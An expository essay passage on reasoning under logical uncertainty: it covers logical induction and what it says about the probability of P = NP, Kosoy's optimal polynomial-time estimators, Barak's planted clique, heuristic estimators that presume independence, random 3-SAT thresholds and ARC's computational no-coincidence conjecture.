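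Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of proved sentences, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every world consistent with that list, so the shares are worth at least $10 together. If the reasoner keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit.

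Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them, and Garrabrant and colleagues call a computable sequence of such prices a logical inductor. Prices can satisfy the criterion despite individual mistakes. A trader that takes a million dollars from the reasoner and then makes no further profit has not exploited the prices, nor has one that wins ever larger sums by risking ever larger losses.

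### Setting prices that no trader can beat

It is not obvious that any program can produce such prices, because the traders react to today's prices, and those prices have to reflect the traders' reactions. This circularity is most direct for a sentence that refers to its own price, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the sentence is true, so traders should buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would be stable.

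The continuity rule solves this problem. A trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must order nothing at some price in between. For a whole list of sentences at once, Garrabrant and colleagues adjust each price by the number of shares that the trader would order at the current prices:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered)).

This rule maps lists of prices continuously to lists of prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys shares in a sentence only at $1 and sells them only at $0, and neither trade can make a profit in any world.

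With several traders, the fixed point is a compromise between them. Suppose one trader orders 0.8 − x shares in a sentence at price x, and another orders 2(0.5 − x) shares. Together they order 1.8 − 3x shares, which is zero at a price of 60 cents. At that price, the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1, so this one given trader cannot exploit the prices.

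To make the prices safe against all efficient traders, Garrabrant and colleagues merge the traders into a single firm. They list every pair of a program and a polynomial, run each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and ignore it that day if it has not produced a valid strategy. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. The kth trader starts on day k, so the firm handles only finitely many at a time. The firm also runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and scales down the copy's orders so that it cannot lose more than b dollars in any open world. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.

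Suppose trader k exploits the prices and never risks more than b dollars. The firm then receives a fixed fraction, 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, of an unlimited gain. The other copies together can lose at most $2, because the weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm would exploit the prices too. But the program sets the prices so that the firm gains less than $1 in total, so no efficient trader exploits them.

### The price of "P = NP"

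Suppose the deductive process lists the theorems of a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, and consider the sentence "P = NP", written in the language of arithmetic. Its price converges to a limit. If the price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining more than 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share. The price therefore cannot swing between those levels forever, and the same argument works for any other pair of levels.

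The probabilities converge for every computable order in which the theorems might appear. Demski's manipulator would fail against a logical inductor, since endless swings in the inductor's prices would let traders exploit it.

The value of the limit depends on what the theory can prove.

| What the theory does with "P = NP" | Limit of the price | Trader who would profit from any other limit |
|---|---|---|
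| Proves it | 1 | Buys a share every day after the proof appears |
| Refutes it | 0 | Sells a share every day after the refutation appears |
| Neither | Strictly between 0 and 1 | Buys ever cheaper shares if the price sinks towards 0, or does the reverse if it rises towards 1 |

If the sentence is provable but its price settled at 90 cents, the trader in the first row would eventually gain about 10 cents a day without risk. If it is refutable but its price settled at 3 cents, the trader in the second row would collect about 3 cents a day for shares that never pay out.

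The last row requires a more complex trading strategy. A trader starts with $1 and buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than its dollar. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. The theory does not refute "P = NP", so on every day some open world makes it true, and in that world every share is worth $1. The trader would have unlimited gains after risking only $1, which the criterion rules out, so the limit must be above 0. A similar strategy that sells shares as the price approaches $1 shows that the limit must be below 1.

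Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a bound on how close to 0 or 1 the limit can come. Let κ(φ) be the description length of φ, roughly the number of bits in the shortest computer code that prints it. There is a constant C > 0 such that, for every sentence φ that the theory does not refute,

p∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)),

where p∞(φ) is the limit of the price. If the theory does not prove φ, the limit is at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)). Simple sentences therefore stay further from the extremes than complicated ones. If the shortest description of "P = NP" took 1,000 bits, its floor would be about C × 10⁻³⁰¹. That leaves room for a limit of 3 per cent or of 97 per cent, and none of these theorems favours one over the other.

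In this third case, the limit may also be far from the truth, because logical inductors do not satisfy the Gaifman condition. No computable sequence of credences can converge to coherent credences that satisfy it.

The limiting probabilities are coherent, so if the theory proves that one statement implies another, the second has at least as high a limiting probability as the first. For example, P = NP implies that a polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists, so the limiting probability that such an algorithm exists is at least as high as the limiting probability that P = NP.

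A logical inductor can also assign prices on the assumption that P = NP. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. If "P = NP" is consistent with the theory, these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with "P = NP" as an extra axiom. The conditional price of "factoring has a polynomial-time algorithm" then tends to 1. If the theory refutes "P = NP", the price in the denominator tends to zero and this result no longer gives useful guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear how well their method handles questions about impossible assumptions. Because P versus NP is unsolved, questions about what would follow from P = NP may be of this kind.

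### A family of halting programs

The results about a single sentence describe only the limit of its price. For an infinite family of sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues prove the more useful result that prices can become accurate long before the deductive process settles those sentences.

Suppose we have a list of programs that can be written out quickly, and let sₙ be the sentence "program n halts within f(n) steps". The function f can be any computable function, even 2^(2ⁿ). Running program n for f(n) steps settles sₙ, but with f(n) = 2^(2ⁿ) and n = 10, this takes up to 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far more than any physical computer could carry out. The sentence sₙ is still easy to write down, because it contains the definition of f rather than the value f(n).

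If every program on the list meets its deadline, the price of sₙ on day n tends to 1 as n grows, and if every program misses its deadline, the price tends to 0. This follows from a theorem called provability induction. If a program can generate a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in polynomial time, then pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, no matter how long the proofs are. If the sentences are all refutable instead, it tends to 0.

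To see why, suppose that every program on the list meets its deadline but that the price of s₁₀₀ on day 100 is only 80 cents. A trader who trusts the pattern buys one share, then buys nothing more until the deductive process confirms s₁₀₀, which may take an astronomical number of days. Once s₁₀₀ is confirmed, the trader has a certain profit of 20 cents and looks for the next underpriced sentence. If the market kept pricing new sentences at 80 cents or less, the trader would make infinitely many such profits without ever risking more than $1. A logical inductor can therefore underprice the pattern by that much only finitely many times.

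Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction to the way G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced correct formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one long before he could prove it.

If program n never halts but the theory cannot prove this, then the theory neither proves nor refutes the sentence "program n halts". The probability of that sentence, which sets no deadline, therefore tends to a limit above zero. But if none of the programs on the list ever halts, the probability of sₙ on day n still tends to 0 for every computable f. The reasoner stops expecting the programs to halt by any deadline it can compute, but it never rules out that they halt some day.

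Most lists contain both kinds of program. Suppose 30 per cent of the programs meet their deadlines, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out an infinite sublist with a different percentage. Then the price of sₙ on day n tends to 0.3. The same theorem justifies a credence of one tenth that a remote digit of π is a 7, if such digits are hard to predict. If an efficient method can pick out a sublist on which every program meets its deadline, the prices on that sublist tend to 1.

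### From families back to P = NP

These theorems also apply to any program proposed as a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. Fix a program M and an exponent k, and let cₙ be the sentence "M gives the right answer within |x|ᵏ + k steps for every formula x of length up to 2ⁿ". A long enough computation can settle each cₙ. If M succeeds within this time bound on every formula, every cₙ is a theorem and its probability on day n tends to 1, even if the theory cannot prove that M succeeds at all lengths. If M fails on any formula, cₙ is refutable for all large enough n and its probability on day n tends to 0.

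If "M works on every formula" is true but unprovable, its probability tends to a limit below 1, although the probability of each cₙ tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a parallel result about the consistency of Peano arithmetic. For any computable function f and large enough n, a logical inductor on day n assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction. The probability of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove it.

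A researcher who watched the probability assigned to cₙ for one candidate could become confident in that candidate. If the candidate failed, however, no theorem about families determines how much the failure should lower the probability of "P = NP".

Calibration is another property that holds for families of sentences but helps little here. Suppose a program efficiently generates a sequence of decidable sentences, and a logical inductor assigns infinitely many of them a probability of about 0.8, each on its own day. If the fraction of these that are true converges, it converges to about 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the fraction may not converge. They describe blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where every sentence in a block is true if one remote digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A probability of 0.5 is right for each sentence, yet after a block of a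 million true sentences, the reasoner's record looks very badly calibrated.

Either all NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms or none do, so someone who gives each problem a 3 per cent chance of having one has in effect made a single prediction. Its outcome will provide little evidence about that person's calibration.

### No date by which the price is right

All of these guarantees concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Their example sets every price to zero on day 23, but one could also replace all the prices from the first trillion days with arbitrary ones. So the criterion allows any price for "P = NP" on a given day, and a price of 3 cents today is compatible with every row of the table.

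*Logical Induction* opens with the question of how much Zhang's 2014 theorem on gaps between primes should have raised mathematicians' credence in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The paper's theory guarantees that its reasoner will eventually make good use of efficiently recognisable patterns, but it does not determine how much a single new theorem should immediately change the probability of a given conjecture.

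No program can compute, for every sentence φ and every margin ε, a deadline after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Such a program would let us decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, and no program can do that. To decide whether φ is a theorem, we would run two searches at once. One would look for a proof of φ. The other would look for a day after the deadline for some ε on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or lower. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, the limit of its price is below 1, so the second search succeeds.

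The procedure is also extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. Each day the program tries one list of prices after another, and for each list it checks the firm's profit under every assignment of true or false to the relevant sentences. With only 100 sentences, that means 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, checks per list. To enforce the budgets, the program must also work out which worlds are open by deciding whether collections of logical formulas have satisfying assignments, which is the same kind of problem as 3-SAT. A reasoner using this procedure to form a credence about P = NP would have to solve many instances of an NP-complete problem every day.

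The reasoner therefore gets far more computing time than the traders it has to withstand. MacFie's seller of satisfiability bets, by contrast, had only polynomial time. A logical inductor can use less computing time if it is protected only against weaker traders, such as those that run in time n², but it may then miss patterns that take longer to find.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which describes an ideal predictor that no computer can run. That predictor combines the forecasts of many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. Practical methods in statistics and machine learning use the same basic idea, and Garrabrant and colleagues hope their market will inspire usable methods too. The market is distinctive because a trader can improve the prices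 by correcting one inconsistency, even if the trader cannot predict anything itself.

A logical inductor also cannot concentrate its computation on the one sentence that a decision depends on, which is a problem when time is limited. It is also hard to see why it changes a particular probability. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, that the updating mechanism is not very transparent and that a more principled account of individual updates may exist. Eisenstat's random-draw construction is easier to follow because each change in it is an ordinary probabilistic update.

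### Can such prices guide a decision?

One objection to the framework is that, even if the mathematics is correct, it doesn't give people credences they should act on. Suppose someone has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Their other beliefs may logically determine whether its probability is zero or positive, but working out which would take more than polynomial time. The criterion rules out only mistakes that efficient traders can exploit, so it seems to allow either answer, although one may justify large precautions and the other none.

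Someone who gives a sentence a credence of zero should be willing to give away shares in it, and will lose money if they later raise the price. If the price stays at zero forever and the theory never refutes the sentence, a trader can collect a free share every day. The trader risks nothing, and the value of its holdings grows without limit in some world the theory has not ruled out, so the logical induction criterion forbids such prices.

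This reply answers the worry that a credence stays at zero for ever, but the objection is about the credence on the day of the decision. A logical inductor may assign a price of zero that day and correct it later. The criterion permits this because the resulting loss is finite. One bad day hardly matters to a trader who returns to the market every day, but a government choosing a cipher for the next thirty years makes one very large bet, and could lose most of what it cares about before the prices become reliable.

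A cautious person could decide never to assign a credence of exactly zero to anything they have not refuted. The objector answers that there are endless conceivable catastrophes about which nobody can work out much, and if each gets some positive probability, ever less likely but ever larger disasters could take up most of the available resources. This resembles Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration.

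Defenders of the framework can reply that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have to decide how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous losses, perhaps by being averse to risk or by giving less weight to probabilities that rest on little evidence. The objector can accept this and still maintain that limited computation makes the problem worse, because the small probability might contradict the reasoner's other beliefs and checking could be infeasible. Nobody suspects such a contradiction in the original wager.

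The objection is correct that the criterion does not determine which credence a person should use today. But the theorems about limits and families of sentences greatly restrict a logical inductor's credences in the long run, so the objection goes too far if it implies that those credences can stay arbitrary forever. Someone who must act sooner needs further reasons to prefer one credence to another, such as evidence about how similar questions have turned out.

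### The framework ten years on

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the criterion in essentially its original form. It introduces the criterion while discussing programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate, by Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. But a practical version can search only for proofs up to some length, and it responds to a failed search in the same way whether cooperation is very likely or very unlikely.

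Levine suggests that a program facing an unfamiliar opponent may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and that logical induction is one way to provide it. Traders would buy and sell the sentence "the opponent cooperates", and its price would change as the deductive process listed more theorems. The open problem he poses in this part of the survey is how much longer a proof has to be for a version of Löb's theorem with bounded proofs to work, not how quickly a logical inductor's prices become accurate.

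For a single meeting with one opponent, that speed matters most, and the theorems guarantee nothing about the price on the day of the meeting. The theorems would help a program that met an endless series of opponents, if some efficient program could generate the opponents' source code. If every opponent cooperated, and the theory could prove this for each one separately, the price of "opponent n cooperates" on day n would tend to 1. The program could then come to trust new opponents before finding a proof about them.

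## Can estimates be judged against everything a fast program could predict?

A logical inductor's prices eventually become reliable, but the theory doesn't specify when, and computing them takes far more time than the traders have. Other researchers instead fix how long a program may run and look for the best credences any program could produce in that time.

### First digits that nobody can compute

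Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a minimum standard for such credences. The nth sentence in the test is "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", where 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3 that grows extremely fast as n increases. The first of these numbers is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, each 3 being the exponent of the one below it, and nobody is ever likely to learn its first digit.

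A program without time to compute the digit can still give a sensible answer. In many naturally occurring lists of numbers, about 30 per cent start with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. Under this pattern, called Benford's law, the share of numbers starting with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The powers of 3 provably follow it. A number starts with a 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301, and for 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, these fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A program passes the Benford test if it runs within a time limit that grows more slowly than 3↑ⁿ3, and the probability it assigns to the nth sentence tends to log₁₀ 2 as n increases.

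A program that prints 0.30103 whatever the question also passes, so Garrabrant and colleagues define a harder version. It covers every sequence of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look like flips of a coin with some bias p. To make "look like" precise, they let any program of k bits pick out some of the sentences within the time limit. Among the first m that it picks, the share of true ones must satisfy

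|share − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m,

where the constant c is the same for all programs. A real coin's share of heads also strays from p by roughly 1/√m, and the slowly growing factor √(log log m) is just large enough for a real coin to stay within the bound forever. The factor k gives longer programs more room, because there are so many of them that some will find a pattern by luck.

Their algorithm passes the harder test by using sentences it has had time to settle. Given a new sentence, it runs through short programs that pick out classes containing it, such as "sentences about the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3". It counts how many settled members of these classes and their overlaps are true, then outputs the probability that best fits the counts, giving more weight to classes with short descriptions. It would not reach 0.301 in any realistic time, because even the third sentence would take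 too long to settle.

No one has proved that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 look random to every fast program. If a fast program could pick out the values of n for which the first digit is 1, then 0.301 would be a poor estimate of the probability that the digit is 1 for a given n.

### The smallest error in polynomial time

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, judges credences by their average error over questions from a random source. In the opening example, a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers ten to one that the number is composite. About 6 per cent of numbers this size are prime. The bettor can check mentally that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, which multiplies the chance that it is prime by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to a little under a quarter. At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if that chance is above one in eleven, so the bettor accepts. The bet was a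 good one, even though the bettor loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28,099. With more time, the bettor could have tried dividing by 7, 11, 13 and later primes, and their credence that the number was prime would have climbed to just over 60 per cent before falling to zero at 271.

A computer would not need to guess here, since primality has a polynomial-time test. Kosoy's definition is meant for problems with no known fast test. For each size k, a distribution supplies the questions x, and f(x) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a polynomial-time program that outputs a number for each x. It is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

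E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other inverse power of k. P may have a large error, as long as no fast program does noticeably better.

Optimal estimators are calibrated because a miscalibrated one is easy to improve. Suppose P outputs about 0.7 on a fifth of the questions, but the answer is yes for only half of those. Another estimator can run P and subtract 0.2 whenever the output is about 0.7. This takes hardly any extra time and lowers the average squared error by 0.04 on those questions and by 0.008 overall. For large k, this improvement is far larger than ε(k), so P is not optimal.

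In general, if P's outputs fall into some range on a share α of the questions, the frequency of yes-answers on those questions can lie outside the range by at most about √(ε/α), so the guarantee is weak for outputs that P rarely gives. The rival also needs the amount to subtract, which may vary with k, so the proof lets estimators use advice, a short string of extra information for each size.

The argument extends to any other pattern in P's errors. If a fast program's output were noticeably correlated with P(x) − f(x), a rival estimator could use that output to correct P. From this, Kosoy derives counterparts of the usual rules of probability, such as that optimal estimates for two incompatible claims add up to an optimal estimate for the claim that one or the other is true. Any two optimal estimators for the same source also differ very little on average, so the source and the time limit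 determine the credence for nearly all questions.

### What the best guess depends on

Showing that an estimator is optimal means showing that no polynomial-time program does better. This is a lower bound, and Kosoy's simplest example has to assume one. It assumes a function g that never gives two strings the same value and is one-way, meaning easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. The estimator sees g(x) and y but not x, where x and y are random bit strings. It has to estimate the probability that x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of places. Kosoy proves that if g is one-way, always answering one half is optimal. The average squared error is 0.25, the same as for a fair coin, even though g(x) determines x and therefore the answer.

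Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a fast program could recover x from g(x) and answer without error. So whether one half is the best credence for these questions depends on an unsolved problem about algorithms. The subexponential 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in October 2026 would not settle that problem, because a one-way function only has to be hard for polynomial-time programs to invert.

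Kosoy proves without any such assumption that optimal estimators exist in two broad settings. The ε in these results is looser, and has to be small only on a weighted average over time limits. If estimators may use enough advice, every source of questions has an optimal estimator. The advice for each size and time limit is the short program with the smallest error, though finding that program may take enormous computation or be impossible.

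Optimal estimators also exist when a program can generate random questions together with their answers. For example, it can multiply two random primes and ask for the last digit of the smaller one. The estimator generates a batch of solved questions, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the most accurate program to answer the new one. With a limit of a million steps per run, Kosoy's construction tries about a million programs, each at most 19 bits long (less than three characters of text), on 130,321 questions. At a billion steps a second, this can take four years.

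Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose that all questions of the same size have the same answer. One program always outputs 1 and another always outputs 0, so at each size one of them is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do about as well as the better one at every size, so it exists only if a fast program can solve the problem almost exactly. If the problem is in NP and has no known fast algorithm, nobody can currently prove that it lacks an optimal estimator, because that would prove P ≠ NP.

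### Is vertex 17 in the clique?

Kosoy's scores are averages, but people often want a credence about one particular object. In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak asks what someone with limited computing time knows about a clique hidden in a network. A network is a set of points, called vertices, with links between some of them, and a clique is a set of vertices that are all linked to each other.

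For example, someone could link each pair of 10,000 vertices with probability one half, then choose 40 vertices at random and link all of them to each other, planting a clique. Cliques that arise by chance in such a network have at most about 20 vertices, so with unlimited time one could find the planted clique with near certainty. But no known polynomial-time method keeps finding planted cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices as networks grow. Barak considers cliques of n^0.49 vertices out of n, just below that size.

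The network determines whether vertex 17 is in the clique, but someone with only a few seconds has to guess. Before they look at any links, their credence should be 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent. A vertex outside the clique has about 5,000 links, give or take 50. A member averages 5,020, because its 39 links to the rest of the clique are certain. If vertex 17 has 5,100 links, a count about twice as likely for a member as for a non-member, the credence rises to about 0.8 per cent. Counting the triangles that include vertex 17 would change it again.

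Barak wants such credences to be right on average over randomly planted cliques, and to respect whatever one can infer quickly. For instance, if vertices 17 and 27 are not linked, the credence that both are in the clique must be zero.

Suppose someone lied and there is no planted clique. A person with limited time cannot tell, so they must give vertex 17 some chance of belonging to a clique that does not exist. Barak compares this to the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. Similarly, someone who cannot tell whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution may assign a probability to variable 17 being true in a solution, even if there is none.

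Barak and five colleagues used this idea to prove a limit on the sum of squares family of algorithms, which includes many of the best known methods. For random networks with no planted clique, they constructed estimates about a fictional clique that satisfy every consistency condition these algorithms can check, so the algorithms cannot rule the clique out. The proof does not cover other fast programs, and Barak thinks a fuller theory of what bounded observers know is still to come.

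### Presuming independence

None of this gives a general way to find good estimates. Mathematicians often start by treating two facts as unrelated until an argument shows that they are related. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want to turn this habit into a precise method in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit, so under this assumption the twin prime conjecture is almost certainly true. Further arguments refine the estimate. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

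The same reasoning, applied to x and x + 1, predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one number in each pair is even. The near-certainty that there are infinitely many twin primes therefore accounts for chance, but not for the possibility of an unnoticed connection between whether x is prime and whether x + 2 is.

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical claim or quantity, and any set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess. They list six conditions it should meet, including respecting proofs, ignoring repeated arguments, and multiplying the probabilities of two claims when no argument connects them. They knew of no estimator that meets all six.

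Estimating the output of even a small logic circuit can be difficult. In one example, a circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of two intermediate bits is 1. Each intermediate bit is 1 with probability 3/8, so presuming independence gives 2 · (3/8) · (5/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. But the two bits share an input and are usually equal, so the true probability is 0.25. An estimator could track how each pair of bits is related, but it would then also need a rule for estimating how three bits are related from what it knows about pairs.

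A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from it. A manipulator who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this, much as Demski's manipulator chose theorems. Christiano and colleagues therefore want well-understood estimates, such as the one for twin primes, to be stable, meaning that once the estimator has the right argument, no set of misleading arguments should move the estimate far. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, which is similar to Kosoy's requirement that no fast program can predict them.

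Christiano and colleagues point out that logical inductors do not automatically recognise such arguments. This argument would not lead an inductor to raise the price of the twin prime conjecture, although the inductor would eventually learn to rely on arguments of this kind if their predictions kept coming true.

For P = NP, the presumption of independence alone gives a useless answer. If a program's answers for different formulas are right or wrong independently, the chance that it is right about all of them is zero. This holds for every program, so P = NP gets probability zero. The same reasoning gives probability zero to the existence of a fast primality test, but one exists. A correct algorithm gives a common reason for the answers to be right on all inputs, and the calculation leaves out such reasons.

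### A formula with 150,000 solutions on average

Random 3-SAT formulas show a less obvious failure. In the usual model, one draws each clause at random, independently of the others. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and 430 clauses. A given assignment violates a clause with probability 1/8, since all three literals have to be false. It satisfies all 430 with probability (7/8)⁴³⁰, about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁵. There are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, so the average number of solutions is

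2¹⁰⁰ · (7/8)⁴³⁰ ≈ 150,000.

If each assignment succeeded or failed independently, the chance that a formula has no solution would be about e^(−150,000), so practically every formula would have a solution. In experiments, only about half of the formulas of this size and density have one.

The average is correct, but a formula with one solution usually has thousands. Given a solution, a clause depends on a single variable if only one of its three literals is true. On average this is so for 3/7 of the clauses, or about 184. Spread at random over 100 variables, these clauses leave about 16 variables that no clause depends on. Flipping any one of the 16 gives another solution, and so do many combinations of flips. If half the formulas have no solution, the rest must have 300,000 solutions each on average.

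The average becomes more misleading as formulas grow. At 4.3 clauses per variable, formulas with 1,000 variables have about 5 × 10⁵¹ solutions on average. But calculations from statistical physics put the threshold at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and above it the share of formulas with any solution tends to zero. The average stays above 1 until about 5.19 clauses per variable. For clauses with k literals, *The asymptotic k-SAT threshold* (Coja-Oghlan and Panagiotou, 2013) gives the physicists' prediction for the threshold as 2ᵏ ln 2 − ½(1 + ln 2) + εₖ, where εₖ tends to 0 as k grows. For large k, the average falls below 1 at about half a clause per variable above the predicted threshold.

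The share of formulas with a solution cannot exceed the average number of solutions per formula, so a small average means that few formulas have one. With 100 variables and 550 clauses, the average is about 0.016, so at most 1.6 per cent of formulas have a solution. A large average does not guarantee that many formulas have one.

Someone who knows only the numbers 100 and 430 should therefore have a credence of about one half that the formula has a solution. Answering one half every time gives an average squared error of 0.25, while answering 1, as presuming independence suggests, gives about 0.5. A credence of one half is right only for formulas from the usual source. *On the satisfiability of random 3-SAT formulas with k-wise independent clauses* (Caragiannis, Gravin and Jiang, 2024) studies sources in which each clause is still uniformly random but the clauses can depend on one another.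 For those sources, the right credence given the same two numbers may be different.

### Coincidences and their reasons

When something happens that a calculation of this kind showed to be overwhelmingly unlikely, one might expect to find a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have one. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, there should be some explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center, turns this idea into a precise conjecture. The center studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks, and Christiano and colleagues also did their work there.

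The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a string of the same length and never give two strings the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so one would expect about 2ⁿ of these inputs to have such an output. The chance that none do is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴.

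A similar calculation failed for 3-SAT, so the choice of circuits matters. Researchers conjecture that sufficiently deep random reversible circuits are hard to distinguish from random permutations. Ordinary random circuits do not behave like random functions, and many give the same output for nearly every input, so the Center dropped two earlier versions that used them.

According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. For every circuit with the surprising property, some advice of polynomial length makes the program accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does. Ideally, the advice would describe the structure behind the coincidence. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because zeros at the end always become ones.

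Some unlikely events can be explained by chance alone. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Center, notes that ten bits can describe about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1 per cent chance, about ten should happen by luck.

If the conjecture required the program to reject all circuits without the property, instead of 99 per cent of random ones, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means that formulas without solutions also have short certificates that a program can check. Hilton thinks it very likely that fewer than 1 per cent of random circuits have the property. If so, P = NP would make the conjecture true, because the checking program could ignore the advice and work out whether a circuit has the property. Refuting the conjecture would then prove P ≠ NP. The Center expects that the conjecture is true but that the standard axioms cannot prove it, because a proof would have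 to rule out circuits that have the property by chance.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the Center's 2025 shift towards results that are easier to measure. The usual way to estimate a program's average output is sampling, which means running the program on random inputs. The Center's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a method based on the program's structure can always do at least as well. In 2026, the Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates that beat sampling for a simple type of neural network with many units per layer and random weights. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers further problems, including counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas.

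We may have a good estimate of the fraction of assignments that are solutions and still not know whether there is one. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that for very rare events, a guess of zero has a tiny squared error. In the example with 430 clauses, solutions make up about 10⁻²⁵ of all assignments on average. A guess of zero is therefore almost exactly right about the fraction for nearly every formula, whether the formula has no solution or a million.

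### One question with one answer

Kosoy doubts that sentences such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" have meaningful probabilities in the way that claims about the number plate 7614829 do. A bet on the number plate can be settled with a known amount of computing, but a bet on odd perfect numbers, like one on P = NP, might never be settled. Scoring credences in P = NP alone also doesn't help, because one of MacFie's two tiny programs would get a perfect score.

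If P = NP, some fast program has zero error on every source of 3-SAT formulas. A proof that every fast program has an average error of at least 0.01 on even one source, for all large sizes, would therefore show that P ≠ NP. But an actual program's error gives only an upper bound on the smallest error possible for a fast program. If the best known program had an average error of 0.2 on large formulas near the threshold, there might still be a better fast program that nobody has found. A perfect score on random formulas would not prove P = NP, because the formulas on which the program fails might be too rare to appear in the test.

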